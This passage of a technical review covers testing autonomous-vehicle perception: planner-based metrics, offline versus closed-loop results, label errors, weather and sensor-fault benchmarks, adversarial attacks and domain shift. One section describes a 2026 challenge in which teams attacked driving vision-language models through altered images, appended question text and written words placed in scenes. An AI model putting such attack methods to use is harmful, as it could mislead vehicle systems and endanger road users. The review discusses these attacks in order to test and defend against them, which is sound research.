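### Measuring the effect on the planned path

Philion and colleagues use a planner to weight errors, so a missed object that does not change the plan is not penalized. The planner is a neural network trained on about 1.2 million recorded vehicle trajectories from nuScenes. It takes a map and the objects from the previous two seconds, and outputs a probability for each place the car might be during the next four seconds or so.

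The evaluation runs this planner twice, first with the true objects and then with the detector's. The measure, called planning KL-divergence (PKL), is the difference between the two outputs, added up over the future time steps:

PKL = Σ D_KL(p(position | true objects) ‖ p(position | detected objects))

D_KL(P ‖ Q) is the sum of P · ln(P/Q) over all positions. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical. Suppose the planner assigns a 90% probability to stopping and 10% to driving on when given the true objects, but 10% to stopping and 90% to driving on when given detector B's list. The divergence for that time step is 0.9 · ln 9 + 0.1 · ln(1/9), or about 1.76. Detector A's misses don't change the plan, so they add nothing to the divergence.

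In their experiments, removing closer or faster vehicles raised PKL but barely changed NDS. They also chose 75 scenes in which PKL and NDS disagreed and asked online workers which of two sets of detection errors in each scene was more dangerous. In 79% of 730 responses, the workers chose the set with the worse PKL score. The errors were artificial, the workers had no special expertise, and some comments suggested that they had misunderstood the task. The result supports the claim that PKL matches common sense about danger, but does not show that it predicts crashes.

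PKL has several limitations. It assumes that other road users do not react to the car over those few seconds. When the car is waiting at a red light, falsely detecting or missing people on the pavement hardly affects the plan, but Philion and colleagues acknowledge that a robotaxi looking for its passenger would need to detect them. The planner also learned from recorded driving, so if it gives too little weight to pedestrians at the kerb, PKL will penalise missing them too lightly. PKL also penalises harmless changes of plan, such as slowing slightly for no reason.

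The score also depends on the planner. According to *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023), which proposes a related measure, developers should compare scores only if they come from the same planner, and should verify that planner first. In *SafeDrive* (2026), for example, improving the perception model helped the planner DiffusionDrive only a little but helped the paper's own planner substantially. A manufacturer that replaces its planner would therefore have to repeat the evaluation, and two manufacturers with different planners could not compare their results.

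### Do the scores predict how the car drives?

Researchers can test a benchmark score by running many detectors in the same simulated car and checking whether those with better scores cause fewer collisions. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) did this first in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*. They trained eight types of lidar detector and saved each one halfway through training and at the end, giving 16 models. They tested each model on 36 routes of about 1.5 km in dense traffic in the CARLA simulator, using the same tracker, planner and controls.

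All the scores tested correlated strongly with driving performance. For mAP, the correlation was 0.81 with the driving score (a mix of route completion and penalties for collisions and traffic violations) and 0.90 with the number of collisions. NDS did slightly better. Weighting mAP by inverse distance raised its correlation with collisions to 0.955 but lowered its correlation with the driving score. The planner-based measures tested, which compare planned paths in metres, did worse than mAP.

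This is the best evidence for average scores and a serious objection to the claim that mAP has little to do with safety. But with only 16 models, a correlation of 0.85 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.6 to 0.95, so the ranking of the measures is uncertain. Including half-trained models widens the range of quality, which tends to raise correlations, whereas a manufacturer has to choose between good detectors that differ little. Schreier and colleagues also computed the scores from the same drives in which they counted the collisions, so a benchmark recorded elsewhere would probably predict collisions less well. They acknowledge that they used only one planner.

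Liao and colleagues summarise an earlier study in which mAP had a correlation of only 0.70 with the rate of simulated collisions, compared with 0.93 for their own measure, NDS-USC. The comparison comes from the developers of NDS-USC, so an independent test would be useful. In 2026 they extended the comparison to more detectors and found that gains in mAP or NDS may not bring gains in NDS-USC. When they trained an end-to-end model with more weight on the near side of objects, its collision rate fell by nearly 30%.

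Most recent studies test planners and end-to-end models instead of detectors. They compare offline scores, computed on recordings, with scores from closed-loop driving, in which the car's actions affect what happens next. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for models tested both ways. The average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path did not reliably predict the closed-loop driving score. A newer composite score from the NAVSIM benchmark, which includes collisions, staying on the road and progress, predicted it much better.

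| Study | Offline score | Driving result | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schreier and colleagues, 16 detectors | mAP | Collisions | 0.90 |
| | NDS | Collisions | 0.91 |
| | mAP weighted by inverse distance | Collisions | 0.96 |
| | Average change in planned path | Collisions | 0.77 |
| Liao and colleagues, detectors | mAP | Collision rate | 0.70 |
| | NDS | Collision rate | 0.81 |
| | NDS-USC | Collision rate | 0.93 |
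| Wang and colleagues, 7 planners | Distance from the human path | Driving score | −0.36 (not significant) |
| Wang and colleagues, 8 planners | NAVSIM composite | Driving score | 0.90 |
| | NAVSIM collision part alone | Driving score | 0.45 |
| | NAVSIM progress part alone | Driving score | 0.83 |

The detector studies give absolute values, while Wang and colleagues use rank correlations, so the rows are only roughly comparable. In the last two rows, progress predicts the driving score better than avoiding collisions does, partly because the driving score penalises slow cars. SafeDrive had the best collision result of the eight planners but came fifth in the driving score, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its caution. A safety assessor should therefore ask for the collision results as well as the driving score. The eight planners' collision results also ranged only from 97.8 to 99.5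 out of 100, which makes any correlation hard to detect.

Two studies are less encouraging. *iPad* (2025) compares 20 saved versions of one end-to-end model and reports that those with better offline collision scores tended to drive worse in closed-loop tests. This may be because vehicles in a recording do not react to the car. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also finds that standard offline metrics correlate poorly with driving performance. Its own measure, which weights errors by uncertainty, reaches a correlation of 0.69 on a difficult benchmark.

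Closed-loop tests are also limited, because collisions are rare even in simulation. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) compares several perception pipelines, running each three times on 155 simulated routes. The best had 2 preventable collisions in 465 runs and the worst had 8, a difference that could be due to chance. Unnecessary hard braking and missed braking were more informative, but the paper describes its experiment as a test of braking behaviour rather than driving safety.

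### Errors in the reference labels

All these measures compare detections with reference labels, so label errors limit what they can establish. If 1% of the labelled "pedestrians" in a test set are really bushes or posters, a perfect detector has a measured recall of 99%. A test on such data could not confirm a limit of one miss in 5,000, like the one for signs in the previous section, unless someone checked every apparent miss.

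Labelling errors are more dangerous when they leave a pedestrian unlabelled, because the benchmark then doesn't count a failure to detect that person. Suppose that labellers marked 10,000 pedestrians and overlooked another 100, mostly in shadow. A detector finds 9,700 of the first group and 30 of the second. The measured recall is 97.0%, but the true recall is 96.3%, and the benchmark counts the 30 correct detections in the second group as false positives. Retraining the detector to avoid these detections would make it worse at finding people in shadow.

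Simulated data can also contain labelling errors. Volk and colleagues value their virtual scenes because the software places every pedestrian itself, but Lyssenko and colleagues found a labelling error in their CARLA data that made the network appear to have missed a pedestrian at about 52 metres. CARLA did not supply separate outlines for each person, so the team had to reconstruct them, and one reconstructed box contained two people about 52 metres apart.

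The labels are also spaced out in time. In nuScenes they are half a second apart, and a car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres in that time. If a detector misses an object for less than half a second, the score may not be affected. Checking by hand where the detector and the labels disagree will find many mistakes, but not those where both overlook the same person. Finding those requires a second labeller or another sensor.

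### The case for average scores

Philion and colleagues, who want to replace mAP in driving, concede that it is hard to justify weighting some errors more than others without knowing how a detector will be used. Research groups often develop a detector without a particular vehicle in mind, and it may end up in a robotaxi, a lorry or a warehouse robot, which differ in speed and stopping distance. With an average score, researchers can compare detectors without first agreeing on how to weigh minor injuries against deaths.

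Average scores also take much less time to compute than driving tests take to run. In the experiments by Schreier and colleagues, computing the offline scores took about four minutes, whereas driving the 36 routes with one model took three days. At that rate, a team testing 50 versions of a detector would need 150 days on one machine for the driving tests. It makes sense to select the best few versions with mAP or NDS and run driving tests only on those.

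Measures that focus on dangerous errors are also based on fewer cases. In the two-detector example, only 10 of the 100 pedestrians are in the car's path, so a single miss changes the miss rate for that group by 10 percentage points but overall recall by only 1. A developer who wants a reliable figure for the dangerous cases has to collect far more of them, whichever formula the measure uses.

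## Testing robustness to weather, sensor faults and attacks

A perception model can miss a pedestrian because fog hides her, because a lidar fails, or because someone has tampered with what the cameras record. Fog and sensor faults occur by chance, so testers can sample these conditions and estimate how often the model fails in each, but an attacker deliberately looks for the model's weak points. Suppose one sticker pattern in a million makes a detector miss a stop sign. Random dirt will practically never form that pattern, so the detector will pass any test with random dirt, but an attacker needs to find the pattern only once. To test against attacks, testers therefore have to search for the worst input instead of sampling typical ones.

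### How researchers build a corruption benchmark

To test robustness to chance disturbances such as bad weather and sensor faults, researchers usually take a public data set recorded mostly in good weather and add the disturbances with software. This doesn't move the objects, so the original labels remain valid. Researchers call each kind of disturbance a corruption and apply it at several severities.

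Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *MSC-Bench*, disturbed the nuScenes data in 16 ways to test models that combine cameras and lidar. Their three severities have physical units where possible. Fog cuts visibility to 300, 150 or 50 metres, and snow falls at 5, 35 or 70 mm an hour. In the fault tests, two, four or five of the six cameras go dark, or the lidar loses 8, 16 or 20 of its 32 beams. Some tests combine a camera fault with a lidar fault. For each corruption, they compute how much of its normal score a model keeps:

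Resilience score = (score at severity 1 + score at severity 2 + score at severity 3) / (3 · score on undisturbed data)

Of six detectors, the one with the best NDS on undisturbed data was not the most robust. IS-Fusion scored 74.0 on that data but kept only 62% of its score on average across the 16 corruptions. CMT started slightly lower, at 72.9, and kept 67%. BEVFusion, a common starting point for other research, kept 55%.

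Averaging results over severity levels can hide a sudden drop in performance. In this benchmark, fog had little effect when visibility was 300 or 150 metres, but a large effect at 50 metres. A car braking hard from 50 km/h needs only about 23 metres to stop, so it could reasonably still be driving in 50-metre visibility. An assessor therefore needs a separate result for that level.

A relative score also makes weak detectors look better than they are. *MambaFusion* (2026) reproduces results for an older lidar detector, PointPillars, whose mAP is 27.7 out of 100 on undisturbed data and 27.6 in simulated snow. PointPillars keeps nearly all of its score, but that score is poor. Another common measure, the mean corruption error, compares a model's errors with those of a reference model, so it depends on which reference the researchers picked. *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World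 Deployment* (2026) uses this measure for models trained only on undisturbed data. The paper also sets a time limit of 50 or 100 milliseconds per lidar scan on a small onboard computer, which is closer to a safety requirement because a robust result may be useless if it arrives late.

Results from different benchmarks are hard to compare. *DRIVE-C* (2026) has 12 corruptions at five severities, while *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) averages over 27 corruptions and five severities. *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) points out that benchmarks also differ in how they produce each corruption, and treats other groups' published results only as context.

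### Synthetic fog and real fog

Researchers simulate fog because recordings of real fog are scarce. They cannot schedule fog, and fewer people and vehicles are out when it occurs. According to *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026), real recordings also usually lack a visibility measurement, so the project behind the paper added synthetic fog with visibilities of 30, 50 and 75 metres.

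Most simulators for camera images use a formula known as Koschmieder's law:

I = J · t + A · (1 − t), where t = e^(−β · d)

J is a pixel's brightness in the clear image, A is the brightness of the fog, d is the distance to the object and β is the density of the fog. By one common convention, β is about 3 divided by the visibility in metres. A pedestrian 40 metres away keeps 67% of her contrast at a visibility of 300 metres, 45% at 150 metres and only 9% at 50 metres. This may partly explain why the detectors in MSC-Bench handled the first two levels but not the third.

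Fog weakens the returning lidar pulse, and its droplets reflect light, which adds points where there is no object. Not every simulation includes both effects. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) simulates fog by removing more lidar points at longer range, and adds false points only when simulating snow.

Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, tested whether detectors that do well in synthetic fog also do well in real fog. They trained one detector on 270,000 clear images from Waymo's public data set, a second on the same images with synthetic fog at a visibility of 150 metres, and a third with a mixture of visibilities from 50 to 300 metres. In synthetic fog, the detector trained on clear images did noticeably worse than the other two. On 1,140 images of real fog, it had a mean average precision (mAP)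 of 0.065 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the two trained on synthetic fog had 0.063 and 0.059.

The differences are small, and all three detectors were nearly useless on the real images, partly because those images came from another region. Still, the ranking reversed, so a developer who relied on the synthetic test would have picked the wrong detector. People found the new fog more realistic than an older simulator's in 93% of 440 comparisons, but pre-training on it did not produce measurably better detectors.

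Synthetic fog is still useful for finding the visibility at which a detector starts to fail, because the tester can change the fog without changing anything else. The haze test in the stop-sign example worked this way. A developer should confirm the result on at least some recordings of real fog before relying on it in a safety case.

### Results for cameras, lidar and both together

The results below are mAP on nuScenes-C, a version of nuScenes with about 20 corruptions. *MambaFusion* reports the last row from its own tests and the others from an earlier paper.

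| Detector | Sensors | Undisturbed | Snow | Rain | Fog | Strong sunlight | Part of lidar's view lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer | Camera | 41.7 | 5.7 | 25.0 | 32.8 | 41.7 | – |
| CenterPoint | Lidar | 59.3 | 55.9 | 56.1 | 43.8 | 54.2 | 20.8 |
| BEVFusion | Both | 68.5 | 62.8 | 66.1 | 54.1 | 64.4 | 27.2 |
| RoboFusion | Both | 69.9 | 67.1 | 67.6 | 67.0 | 67.2 | 39.5 |
| MambaFusion | Both | 74.9 | 65.2 | 69.3 | 66.5 | 68.0 | 46.0 |

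The camera-only detector loses 86% of its score in simulated snow. Lidar alone does much better in snow, but loses about a quarter of its score in fog. Combining the sensors helps in all four kinds of weather, and the newer fused detectors lose less in fog than BEVFusion does. The camera-only detector scores the same in simulated sunlight as in undisturbed data. This is hard to reconcile with the crashes in glare described earlier, and the simulated glare may be too mild.

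Detectors that fuse camera and lidar data depend more on the lidar. Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*, blurred parts of the camera images to imitate dirty lenses, and separately deleted lidar points. With both sensors in use, the blur reduced BEVFusion's mAP only from 68.5 to 65.7, while deleting lidar points reduced it to 50.1. With cameras alone, the same blur reduced mAP from 35.6 to 20.9. The team deleted points at random across the whole scene, whereas fog mainly removes distant ones, so the result is better evidence about a failing lidar than about weather. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) also reports larger losses from disturbed lidar than from disturbed cameras, in every model tested.

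A detector can perform worse with a faulty sensor than without it. BEVFusion scores 27.2 when the lidar loses part of its view and 27.6 when the software wrongly corrects the lidar points for the car's own movement. Kumar and colleagues measured 35.6 for the same detector with clean cameras and no lidar. The figures come from different papers, but they suggest that BEVFusion would do better in both cases without the lidar data. Cameras can also make detection worse. *RAF* (2026) describes adding a camera to a detector that already combined lidar and radar. This helped in normal weather, but in one set of tests it lowered the 3D detection score in five of seven weather conditions.

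A manufacturer therefore cannot assume that three sensors are safer than two in bad weather. The detector has to give a degraded sensor less weight, and the tests have to include sensors that deliver faulty data rather than none.

### Choosing which combinations to test

Benchmarks mostly test one disturbance at a time, or a few chosen pairs. On the road, low sun can coincide with a scratched lens and a camera shifted by vibration. Situation coverage is a way to track such combinations. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019) defines it as the proportion of all situations the software could conceivably encounter that a test set includes. A list of situations may include some that testing against written requirements would miss, such as overtaking an unusually wide vehicle. A program can also use the list to generate tests. The one in *Intersection focused Situation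 Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) counts how often each situation has occurred and generates the neglected ones next.

Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, apply the idea to camera faults in three steps:

1. Experts list what can degrade the camera and give each factor a few states. A lens scratch, for example, can be insignificant, tolerable for the model, or bad enough to impair detection. The factors fall into five groups: manufacturing differences, ageing, use, environment, and interaction with the rest of the car.
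2. A grid lists the combinations of states within each group. The experts remove impossible combinations, which leaves 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24.
3. Each row of the grid becomes the condition attached to a performance requirement. For example, the detector must identify pedestrians at a crossing from 50 metres away under the conditions in row 1, where the camera is undamaged.

The five grids have 252 rows in total, which a large test programme could cover. But conditions from different groups can occur together, such as a scratched lens (use) and low light (environment). If every row can combine with every row of the other groups, there are about 81 million combinations. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave choosing which combinations to test to future work, and they have not yet tested the method on a detector. Borg and colleagues dealt with the same problem in SMIRK by including every pair of conditions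 at least once.

Covering a row once also proves very little. To show with 95% confidence that a detector fails for at most one sign in 5,000, a tester needs about 15,000 independent approaches without a failure. Testing all 252 rows this way would take almost 3.8 million approaches. Developers therefore have to choose which rows to test this thoroughly, probably based on how often they occur and how badly the detector does in a small first test.

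The table lists "malicious attacks" as a factor that is either true or false. That is enough to remind the team that attacks exist, but testers cannot sample typical attacks the way they can sample scratched lenses. Whether the detector withstands attacks depends on how hard someone searches for one that works.

### Inputs altered on purpose

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered to make a model make a mistake. Some alterations are too small for a person to notice. An image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 colour values, and the model's output depends on all of them. A tiny change to one value has almost no effect, but many such changes can make the model classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign if they all push the output in the same direction. Random noise of the same strength rarely does this, because its effects mostly cancel out.

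Changing every pixel requires access to the camera's data. An attack on the road has to use objects, such as stickers on a sign, and still work from different distances and angles. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and made a sign classifier give a wrong answer of their choice in all of the laboratory images and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car.

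Those percentages do not apply to cars on sale. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security symposium in 2025, tested published attacks against the sign recognition in four commercial car models, and 28 of the 30 attack set-ups failed. The attacks that worked could succeed every time against one function of one car, but they did not work on others.

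The gap exists partly because Eykholt and colleagues knew the inner workings of the model they attacked, whereas outsiders cannot see those of a commercial system. Their classifier also received images already cropped to the sign, while a car has to find the sign first and may use other software to check the result.

The study identifies another likely cause: commercial systems commonly keep a sign in memory once they have recognised it. An attack that hides a stop sign from such a system has to succeed in practically every frame until the car passes the sign. In the stop-sign example, the car gets 41 frames. If an attack works in 84.8% of them, the system reads the sign correctly in the rest. If the frames were independent and one correct reading were enough, the attack would hide the sign on only about one approach in 900. Real frames are not independent, so the true rate would be higher,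 but a per-frame success rate clearly exaggerates the danger. With a fake sign, memory helps the attacker, because the attack may then need to work only briefly.

The study is good evidence that a result on a research model does not predict what happens in a car. It is weaker evidence that commercial cars are secure, since two attack set-ups worked and an attacker could develop a new method for a particular car. The tests also covered sign recognition in cars with drivers, whereas a robotaxi has no driver to notice a stop sign that the system misses.

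### The 2026 challenge on driving VLAs

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) take both text and images as input, so an attacker can manipulate the text as well as the images. *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 54 teams attacked models that answer questions about driving scenes. The report uses "VLA" to mean "vision-language agents", and the contest models answered in words and did not steer a car. Each scene had six camera images and questions with reference answers. Teams could alter the images and add text to the end of a question.

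In the first phase, teams attacked a known model, DriveLM-Agent, on 200 scenes. The 21 teams that qualified for the second phase received 200 new scenes, and the organisers also ran each attack on a second model, Dolphins, whose identity they kept secret. Another language model rated the correctness of each answer from 0 to 100. The score for one question was

(100 − correctness) · image similarity · 0.99^(number of added characters)

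An addition of 50 characters cost a team about 39% of its points, so most of the leading teams concentrated on the images.

The hidden model changed the ranking. The team that led the first phase finished fifth, and the team in 18th place rose to second. A developer who tests only against attacks built for one model may therefore misjudge which attacks are dangerous to another model.

The winning score was 56.8 in the first phase and 76.6 in the second. These scores are not attack success rates, because the formula does not subtract the errors a model makes on unaltered input. If a model answered half the questions wrongly without any attack, a team could earn 50 points on it without altering the input. The scores may be higher in the second phase because of better attacks, harder scenes or a weaker second model.

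The most relevant finding for road safety is probably that words placed in the camera images could mislead the models. Most of the other alterations require access to the image files, but anyone can put words on a poster, and an ordinary advertisement might have a similar effect by accident. Testers should therefore include written text among the natural disturbances for any driving model that can read. *Lost in Fog*, by Priyadershi and Frtunikj, listed among the workshop papers in CVF's *Safe Artificial Intelligence for All Domains* (2026), covers how sensor perturbations expose fragile reasoning in driving VLAs.

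### Adversarial training

The most common defence is to train the model on attacks. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, express this as

minimise over θ: the average of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

Here θ is the model's internal numbers, x an image, y its correct label, δ the alteration and L the size of the error. For each training image, the program searches for the alteration within the limit ε that causes the largest error, then adjusts the model to reduce that error.

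The search makes training several times slower, and accuracy on ordinary images usually falls. On a standard set of small images, Madry and colleagues' defended network labelled 87% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 95% for an undefended one. Under a strong attack, the defended network got about 46% right. The method doesn't guarantee robustness, because a better search may find an alteration that the training missed.

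Adversarial training can also make a model worse in fog. Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019) found in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* that it improved robustness to fine-grained disturbances such as noise but reduced robustness to those that change large areas smoothly, such as fog. A developer who adds this defence should therefore repeat the weather tests.

### What a certificate guarantees

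Randomised smoothing provides a guarantee. Instead of classifying an image once, the system makes many copies, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most frequent answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no alteration smaller than a radius R can change this answer. If p is the probability that the model gives the winning answer on a noisy copy, and p is above one half, then

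R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is 0.25 · 2.33, or about 0.58. The guarantee holds for every method of attack, including methods nobody has invented yet.

The system can't know p exactly, so it estimates a lower limit from the copies, and the guarantee holds with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image. At that rate, a car with a 10-frame-per-second camera would have to run its model a million times a second. Noise also lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified a correct answer within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of images, whereas an ordinary network of the same type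 labels about 76% of undisturbed images correctly.

The certificate guarantees that the model's answer stays the same, but that answer may be wrong. If the model misses a pedestrian in the original image, the certificate can guarantee that the model will continue to miss her. The basic method also handles only one label per image, so a detector that outputs a list of boxes needs an extended version.

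A radius of 0.5 is tiny compared with the changes that weather causes. Spread evenly over the 150,000 colour values of a small image, a change of that size alters each value by about 0.0013, a third of the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store. Fog that shifts every value by 0.1 makes a change of size 39, nearly 80 times the radius. Rain moves edges, adds streaks and hides parts of objects, which changes many pixels by large amounts. Even a sticker that covers 400 pixels and changes their values by 0.5 makes a change of size 17 or so. The certificate is therefore mathematically sound for an attacker who makes very faint changes to the image data, but almost irrelevant to the other disturbances in this section.

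### Do attacks deserve as much effort as weather?

The main argument for putting weather first is frequency. Every car whose ODD includes evenings or winter will meet low sun or fog, and NHTSA counted nine crashes in poor visibility in its Tesla investigation alone. None of the crashes described earlier involved an adversarial example. Someone who wants to cause a crash also has easier methods, such as removing a stop sign, which would endanger human drivers too. The NDSS test also suggests that many published attacks would fail in a real car.

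Those who favor testing against attacks can reply that past frequency is a poor guide to what an attacker will do. Large robotaxi fleets did not exist in 2018, so nobody could have attacked them then. If thousands of cars run the same model, one working attack threatens all of them, and the attacker can choose a junction where a missed sign is especially dangerous. Searching for attacks can also expose naturally occurring weaknesses that a team testing only common weather would miss, as the written words in the VLA challenge suggest.

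On present evidence, weather and sensor faults deserve most of the testing effort. Attacks still need their own tests, because even a very large weather test does not show how the system would handle an attacker deliberately searching for inputs that make it fail. The most useful attack tests would put physically possible objects in front of the complete system, including its tracking and memory, and record whether the car does something dangerous. Much of the research instead measures how small a change to the pixels can fool the system. That matters less for a car, because an attacker with access to the camera's data could presumably replace the whole image.

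### Robustness as a requirement

Developers can turn any of these tests into a requirement if they state the range of conditions and a pass mark for each. For a robotaxi in a town, it might read as follows (all the figures are invented):

"At up to 50 km/h, the perception system shall report a pedestrian in the car's path before the car is within 30 metres of the pedestrian. It may fail to do so for at most one pedestrian in 10,000. This limit applies separately in clear air, in fog with a visibility of 150 to 300 metres, in fog with a visibility of 50 to 150 metres, in rain of up to 20 mm an hour, with one camera dark, and with a quarter of the lidar beams missing. In thicker fog or heavier rain, or with a worse fault, the car shall stop operating."

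A leaderboard ranks detectors by their average score over the corruptions in a benchmark and sets no minimum score, so its ranking can be wrong for a particular car. MambaFusion has an average mAP of 68.5 over all the corruptions in nuScenes-C, compared with 63.9 for RoboFusion. But if a manufacturer requires at least 67 in each of the four kinds of weather in the table, RoboFusion narrowly passes all four, while MambaFusion fails in snow and fog. The threshold of 67 is arbitrary, and mAP is a poor measure of safety for the reasons in the previous section, but the ranking can reverse in the same way under a better measure.

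The average also hides how badly a detector can fail under a particular fault. MambaFusion's score drops by 8.55% on average, but by 39% when the lidar loses part of its view. A paper would list this drop as one result among many, but developers who follow ISO/PAS 8800 would have to report it to the vehicle team if it meant the detector missed a requirement.

The vehicle team also needs to know how long each condition lasts. If the car detects that part of the lidar's view is missing and stops within ten seconds, an mAP of 46 may be tolerable for that long. An mAP of 65 in snow could be the bigger problem, because the car may have to drive with it all afternoon.

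## Testing perception in places and conditions it was not trained on

Most robustness tests disturb images from places represented in the model's training data. In another city, even clear images differ from that data in their signs, vehicles, buildings and light. A detector trained on images from Phoenix can therefore handle simulated rain there but perform poorly in Oslo on a dry afternoon.

### Domains and distribution shift

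A domain is a set of conditions that data come from, such as German cities on dry summer days, recorded with one type of camera. Mathematically, domain d is a probability distribution P_d over pairs of sensor data x and correct outputs y. In notation close to that of *Domain Generalisation via Risk Distribution Matching* (2023), the expected error, or risk, of a model f in that domain is

R_d(f) = average of ℓ(f(x), y), over pairs (x, y) drawn from P_d

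where ℓ is the size of the error on one example. Distribution shift means that the car drives in a domain whose distribution differs from that of the training data. Often only the images change, for example when snow covers the kerb. Sometimes the correct output changes too. A yellow line separates opposing traffic in the United States, but in Germany it marks temporary lanes at roadworks, and no amount of American data can teach a model the German rule.

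*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) distinguishes two research problems by the data available for training. In domain adaptation, developers have labelled data from the training domains and unlabelled data from the target domain, while in domain generalisation they have no data from the target domain. A company that drives camera cars round Oslo and trains on the unlabelled recordings is doing adaptation. If it deploys a model in Oslo without having recorded anything there, it is relying on generalisation.

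### Why a random split hides the problem

Suppose a team records 100 drives in one city at 10 frames a second and puts a random 20% of the frames in the test set. At 50 km/h, consecutive frames are 1.4 metres apart. About 96% of the test frames then have at least one adjacent frame in the training set, showing the same street and often the same pedestrian. A model can therefore score well by memorising the training scenes.

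Keeping all of each drive in one set removes these near-copies, but the test still covers only one city and the weather of those 100 drives. To test perception in other places and conditions, the team has to leave whole cities, seasons or camera types out of the training data.

### The standard experiment

Researchers usually test how perception handles unfamiliar places and conditions by training a segmentation model on one data set and testing it on others with the same 19 classes. GTA5 contains 24,966 images from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Cityscapes has images from 50 cities, mostly in Germany. BDD100K's images come from the United States, and Mapillary's come from around the world. Researchers score the models by mean intersection over union (mIoU).

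In *RobustNet*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2021) measured how much an ordinary network's score drops on a dataset it was not trained on. A network trained on GTA5 scored 73.5 on held-out images from the game but only 29.0 on Cityscapes. One trained on Cityscapes scored 77.5 on held-out Cityscapes images and 45.0 on BDD100K, a drop that testing only on Cityscapes would not have revealed.

The table compares these results with those in *Stronger, Fewer, & Superior* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2023), *SoMA* (Yun, Chae and colleagues, 2024), and *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation* (2026).

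| Method | GTA5 to Cityscapes | GTA5 to BDD100K | GTA5 to Mapillary | Cityscapes to BDD100K | Cityscapes to Mapillary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training, 2021 | 29.0 | 25.1 | 28.2 | 45.0 | 51.7 |
| Choi and colleagues, 2021 | 36.6 | 35.2 | 40.3 | 50.7 | 58.6 |
| Wei and colleagues, 2023 | 66.4 | 60.4 | 66.1 | 65.0 | 72.3 |
| Yun and colleagues, 2024 | 71.8 | 61.3 | 71.7 | 67.0 | 76.5 |
| *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation*, 2026 | 71.3 | 62.5 | 72.0 | 67.6 | 78.5 |

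Most of the gain came between 2021 and 2023, when researchers switched from small networks to large pretrained ones. Since then, models trained on GTA5 have improved by only about two points on BDD100K in three years.

The ACDC data set tests perception on real images taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. The best network from Wei and colleagues, trained only on Cityscapes, scored 79.5 in snow but 70.6 at night. Detection shows a larger drop. Yun and colleagues trained a detector on sunny daytime images and measured mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5. It scored 69.4 on sunny days, 59.3 on clear nights, 51.0 in daytime fog and 47.6 on rainy nights. An older detector in the same comparison fell from 56.1 on sunny days to 16.6 on rainy nights, so the gap has narrowed a lot. But the newer detector still loses almost a third of its score on rainy nights, which is too much to ignore in a car that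 also drives in those conditions.

### Randomising appearance and removing style

One family of methods varies the look of the training images so that the model cannot rely on it. In *Domain Randomization and Pyramid Consistency*, Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2019) repaint synthetic street scenes in the styles of real photographs, then penalise the network during training if its features differ between versions of the same scene. They report that this matches or outperforms adaptation methods that had access to target images. The idea is still in use in a 2026 workshop paper by Bhowmick and colleagues, listed by CVF, on diversifying the textures of simulated pedestrians.

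Choi and colleagues work on the network's internal features instead. Earlier research had found that correlations between these features carry much of an image's style, such as its colours and texture. The method has four steps:

1. Train the network normally for five passes through the data.
2. Feed it each image together with a copy that has altered colours and some blur, and compute the correlations between features for both.
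3. Sort the correlations into three groups by how much they differ between the image and its copy.
4. Continue training with a penalty that pushes the two most variable groups towards zero and leaves the stable group alone.

For a network trained on GTA5, this raised the score on Cityscapes by 7.6 points and lowered the score on GTA5 itself by 1.4 points. The choice of alterations limits what the method can achieve. Colour changes and blur imitate a different camera or a darker evening fairly well, but they give the network no information about a type of lorry it has never seen.

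### Adapting a large pretrained model

DINOv2 is a vision model pretrained on 142 million unlabelled images. Wei and colleagues left it unchanged ("frozen"), trained only a segmentation stage on top of it with GTA5, and averaged 61.1 on the three real data sets. The best earlier specialised method they list averaged 47.1. MAE, another pretrained model of similar size, averaged 43.0, so size does not explain DINOv2's higher score.

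Retraining all of DINOv2's 304 million weights on GTA5 added only 0.6 points. The network fits the game images better but loses some of what it learned in pretraining. Wei and colleagues therefore proposed Rein, which they presented at CVPR 2024. Rein keeps the original layers frozen and inserts a small correction between them:

f_(i+1) = L_(i+1)(f_i + Δf_i)

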